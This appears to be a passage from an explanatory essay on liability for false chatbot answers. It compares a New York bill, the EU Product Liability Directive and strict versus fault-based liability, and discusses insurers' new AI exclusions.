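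Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) makes several good objections to the New York bill. The bill's stated purpose is to stop chatbots from impersonating professionals, but it would also cover a chatbot that never claims to be one. It does not define "substantive". It makes a company liable for "permitting" an answer without specifying whether the company must have been careless, so a court could read the liability as fault-based or strict. Companies would probably disable legal features, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

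The bill's connection to falsehood is also indirect, because it prohibits a category of advice whether or not the advice is true. A correct answer about an appeal deadline could break the law, though it would seldom cause a loss that anyone could sue over. A company might still withhold the answer for fear of a lawsuit.

The article also criticizes the bill for exempting developers that only license their technology to others. This exemption is narrower than the article's example of ChatGPT suggests. Yolin notes that the bill covers any company that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, which should include OpenAI when it runs ChatGPT itself. But if a small company built a legal app on OpenAI's model, only that company would be liable, even for an error it couldn't fix.

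Bloomberg Government instead prefers a law against chatbots that falsely claim to have a licence or a human reviewer. Such a law would be easier to apply, but it would not help someone who gets incorrect dosage information from a chatbot that truthfully describes itself as a machine.

### Whether a false answer is a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is about to extend strict liability to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The directive is due to cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

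That seems to cover chatbots, but one of the directive's recitals (introductory notes that help courts interpret it) states that information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had made a similar distinction in the 2021 *Krone* case, under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service and the printed newspaper was only the medium for it.

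A company whose chatbot gives a wrong dose can argue that, like the newspaper, it only gave the user information, and that its software displayed the information without malfunctioning. A good reply is that a chatbot's software, unlike a newspaper's paper and ink, produces the advice, and producing answers is its main function. If a blood-sugar monitor displayed the wrong number, few people would say that it worked properly and merely supplied information.

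The reply is strongest for an application that calculates doses and weakest for a search summary that repeats what a web page states. General-purpose chatbots fall in between, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided how the directive applies to them.

Even if a false answer can reveal a defect, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and data loss. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property or data that people use only for work. The directive would apply to the earlier examples roughly as follows.

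| False answer | Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong drug dose | Liver damage | Yes, if the answer counts as a defect in software |
| A wrong appeal deadline | A lost claim for money | No |
| A false fraud conviction | A lost flat | No, unless a recognised psychological illness follows |
| A wrong polling date | A lost vote | No |

The directive therefore leaves out most of the harms in the four rulings. The Munich publishers could not use it, because it compensates only individuals and does not cover damage to reputation. Starbuck's distress would be covered only if it amounted to a recognised illness.

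It could help people with physical injuries a great deal. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both the maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product can be liable, so a developer could be liable even if another company built the app. A company also can't exclude its liability in its terms of service.

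Under the directive, a company is liable for an error only if the claimant shows that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts could apply this test to each answer or to the model as a whole. If they judged each answer, a dangerously wrong one might count as a defect, just as a bottle that explodes is defective even if the factory is excellent and only one bottle in a million does so. If they judged the whole model, they would ask whether its error rate was acceptable. That would be close to asking whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a question strict liability is supposed to avoid.

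A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring in national courts by letting judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with financial or reputational losses must therefore rely mainly on national laws, which differ from country to country.

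### Strict or fault-based liability

Strict liability doesn't necessarily make companies more careful. Suppose an application makes 300 harmful errors a year, each costing its victim €1,000. One safeguard costs €50,000 and would prevent 200 of the errors. Another costs €150,000 and would prevent 50 more.

Under fault-based liability, a company should adopt the first safeguard, because a court would probably find it careless not to. It can skip the second, which costs three times as much as the harm it prevents. A strictly liable company would make the same choices, because compensating 50 victims costs less than the second safeguard. In both cases 100 errors remain, and the resulting €100,000 loss falls on the victims under fault-based liability and on the company under strict liability.

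This is a fairness argument for strict liability, at least when the company profits from the answers and the victims could not have protected themselves. Strict liability also spreads the loss among users. If the application has a million users, a loss of €100,000 comes to ten cents each, while a single victim may find €1,000 hard to pay.

Fault-based rules and strict liability create different incentives when courts can't see what precautions a company neglected. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done. Most such evidence is inside the company, in its training decisions and unpublished tests. Under a fault-based rule, a company has little financial reason to pay for a safeguard if it expects nobody to discover its absence. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the errors even if nobody discovered their cause.

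The main argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its answers do, even though it receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an application answers 1,000 questions about tenants' rights. It gets 990 right, each worth €20 to the user, and 10 wrong, each costing the user €1,000. The benefit is €19,800 and the harm is €10,000, so people are better off with the application. But if the company earns €2 per answer, its revenue is €2,000. Under strict liability it would lose €8,000 and would do better financially to stop answering.

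The company could instead charge €12 per answer to cover the harm, but the people who most need free advice might then get none. Strict liability is therefore likely to produce the most refusals where answers are free and users have few alternatives. The Hangzhou court's concern about innovation is plausible for the same reason, although the concern is about losing useful services rather than developers' profits.

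Fault-based liability can have the opposite problem of letting a harmful application continue. If each wrong answer in the example cost €3,000, the total harm would be €30,000, which is more than the application's benefit. A company that had taken every affordable precaution might still keep answering, because it would owe the victims nothing. A court could prevent this only by finding that answering such questions at all was careless.

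The Georgia court objected that strict liability would expose OpenAI to claims however careful it was. That is true, but it does not settle the question. Carmakers face strict liability for defects and still sell cars, though they can include the cost in the price. This is harder for a company whose chatbot answers millions of people for free.

The best liability rule depends on the application. Strict liability makes most sense for physical injuries caused by products sold for diagnosis or dosing, because the company can test the product for its intended use and charge enough to cover claims, while a patient would struggle to prove carelessness. For general questions, a fault-based rule is better at keeping free answers available. Companies should then have to disclose their error rates and precautions, because victims can rarely prove fault without that information.

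Liability for false statements about named people is harder to settle. The people described gain nothing from the answers, which favours strict liability. But a company that had to pay for every such error might refuse to discuss anyone by name, and voters would then lose accurate reports about politicians too. An order to stop repeating a false claim requires no fault and avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't affect other answers. It also doesn't compensate the person for harm already done, so compensation should still be available if the company was careless or ignored a complaint.

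### When insurers exclude AI

Many businesses carry liability insurance so that they can pay compensation they couldn't otherwise afford, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One version excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and defamation, while another excludes defamation but still covers injury and damage. By July, Claims Journal was reporting growing interest in AI exclusions among insurers.

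These exclusions matter most for small deployers. Suppose a company with €200,000 in assets offers a medical app, and a wrong answer causes €1 million of harm. Insurance might cover the full amount, but without it the patient gets at most €200,000, even under strict liability. The company also has less reason to buy safeguards against very large losses, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Insurance can weaken incentives too, since a fully insured company does not pay for its own errors. Insurers can correct for this by charging companies less if they test their products. But they need reliable error rates to set such prices, and many deployers have never measured theirs. A legislature that introduces strict liability for medical apps could also require insurance, as many countries do for cars. It would first have to make sure insurers were willing to sell it. If they were not, the requirement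 would keep every uninsured app off the market, including those that give better advice than their users could otherwise get.
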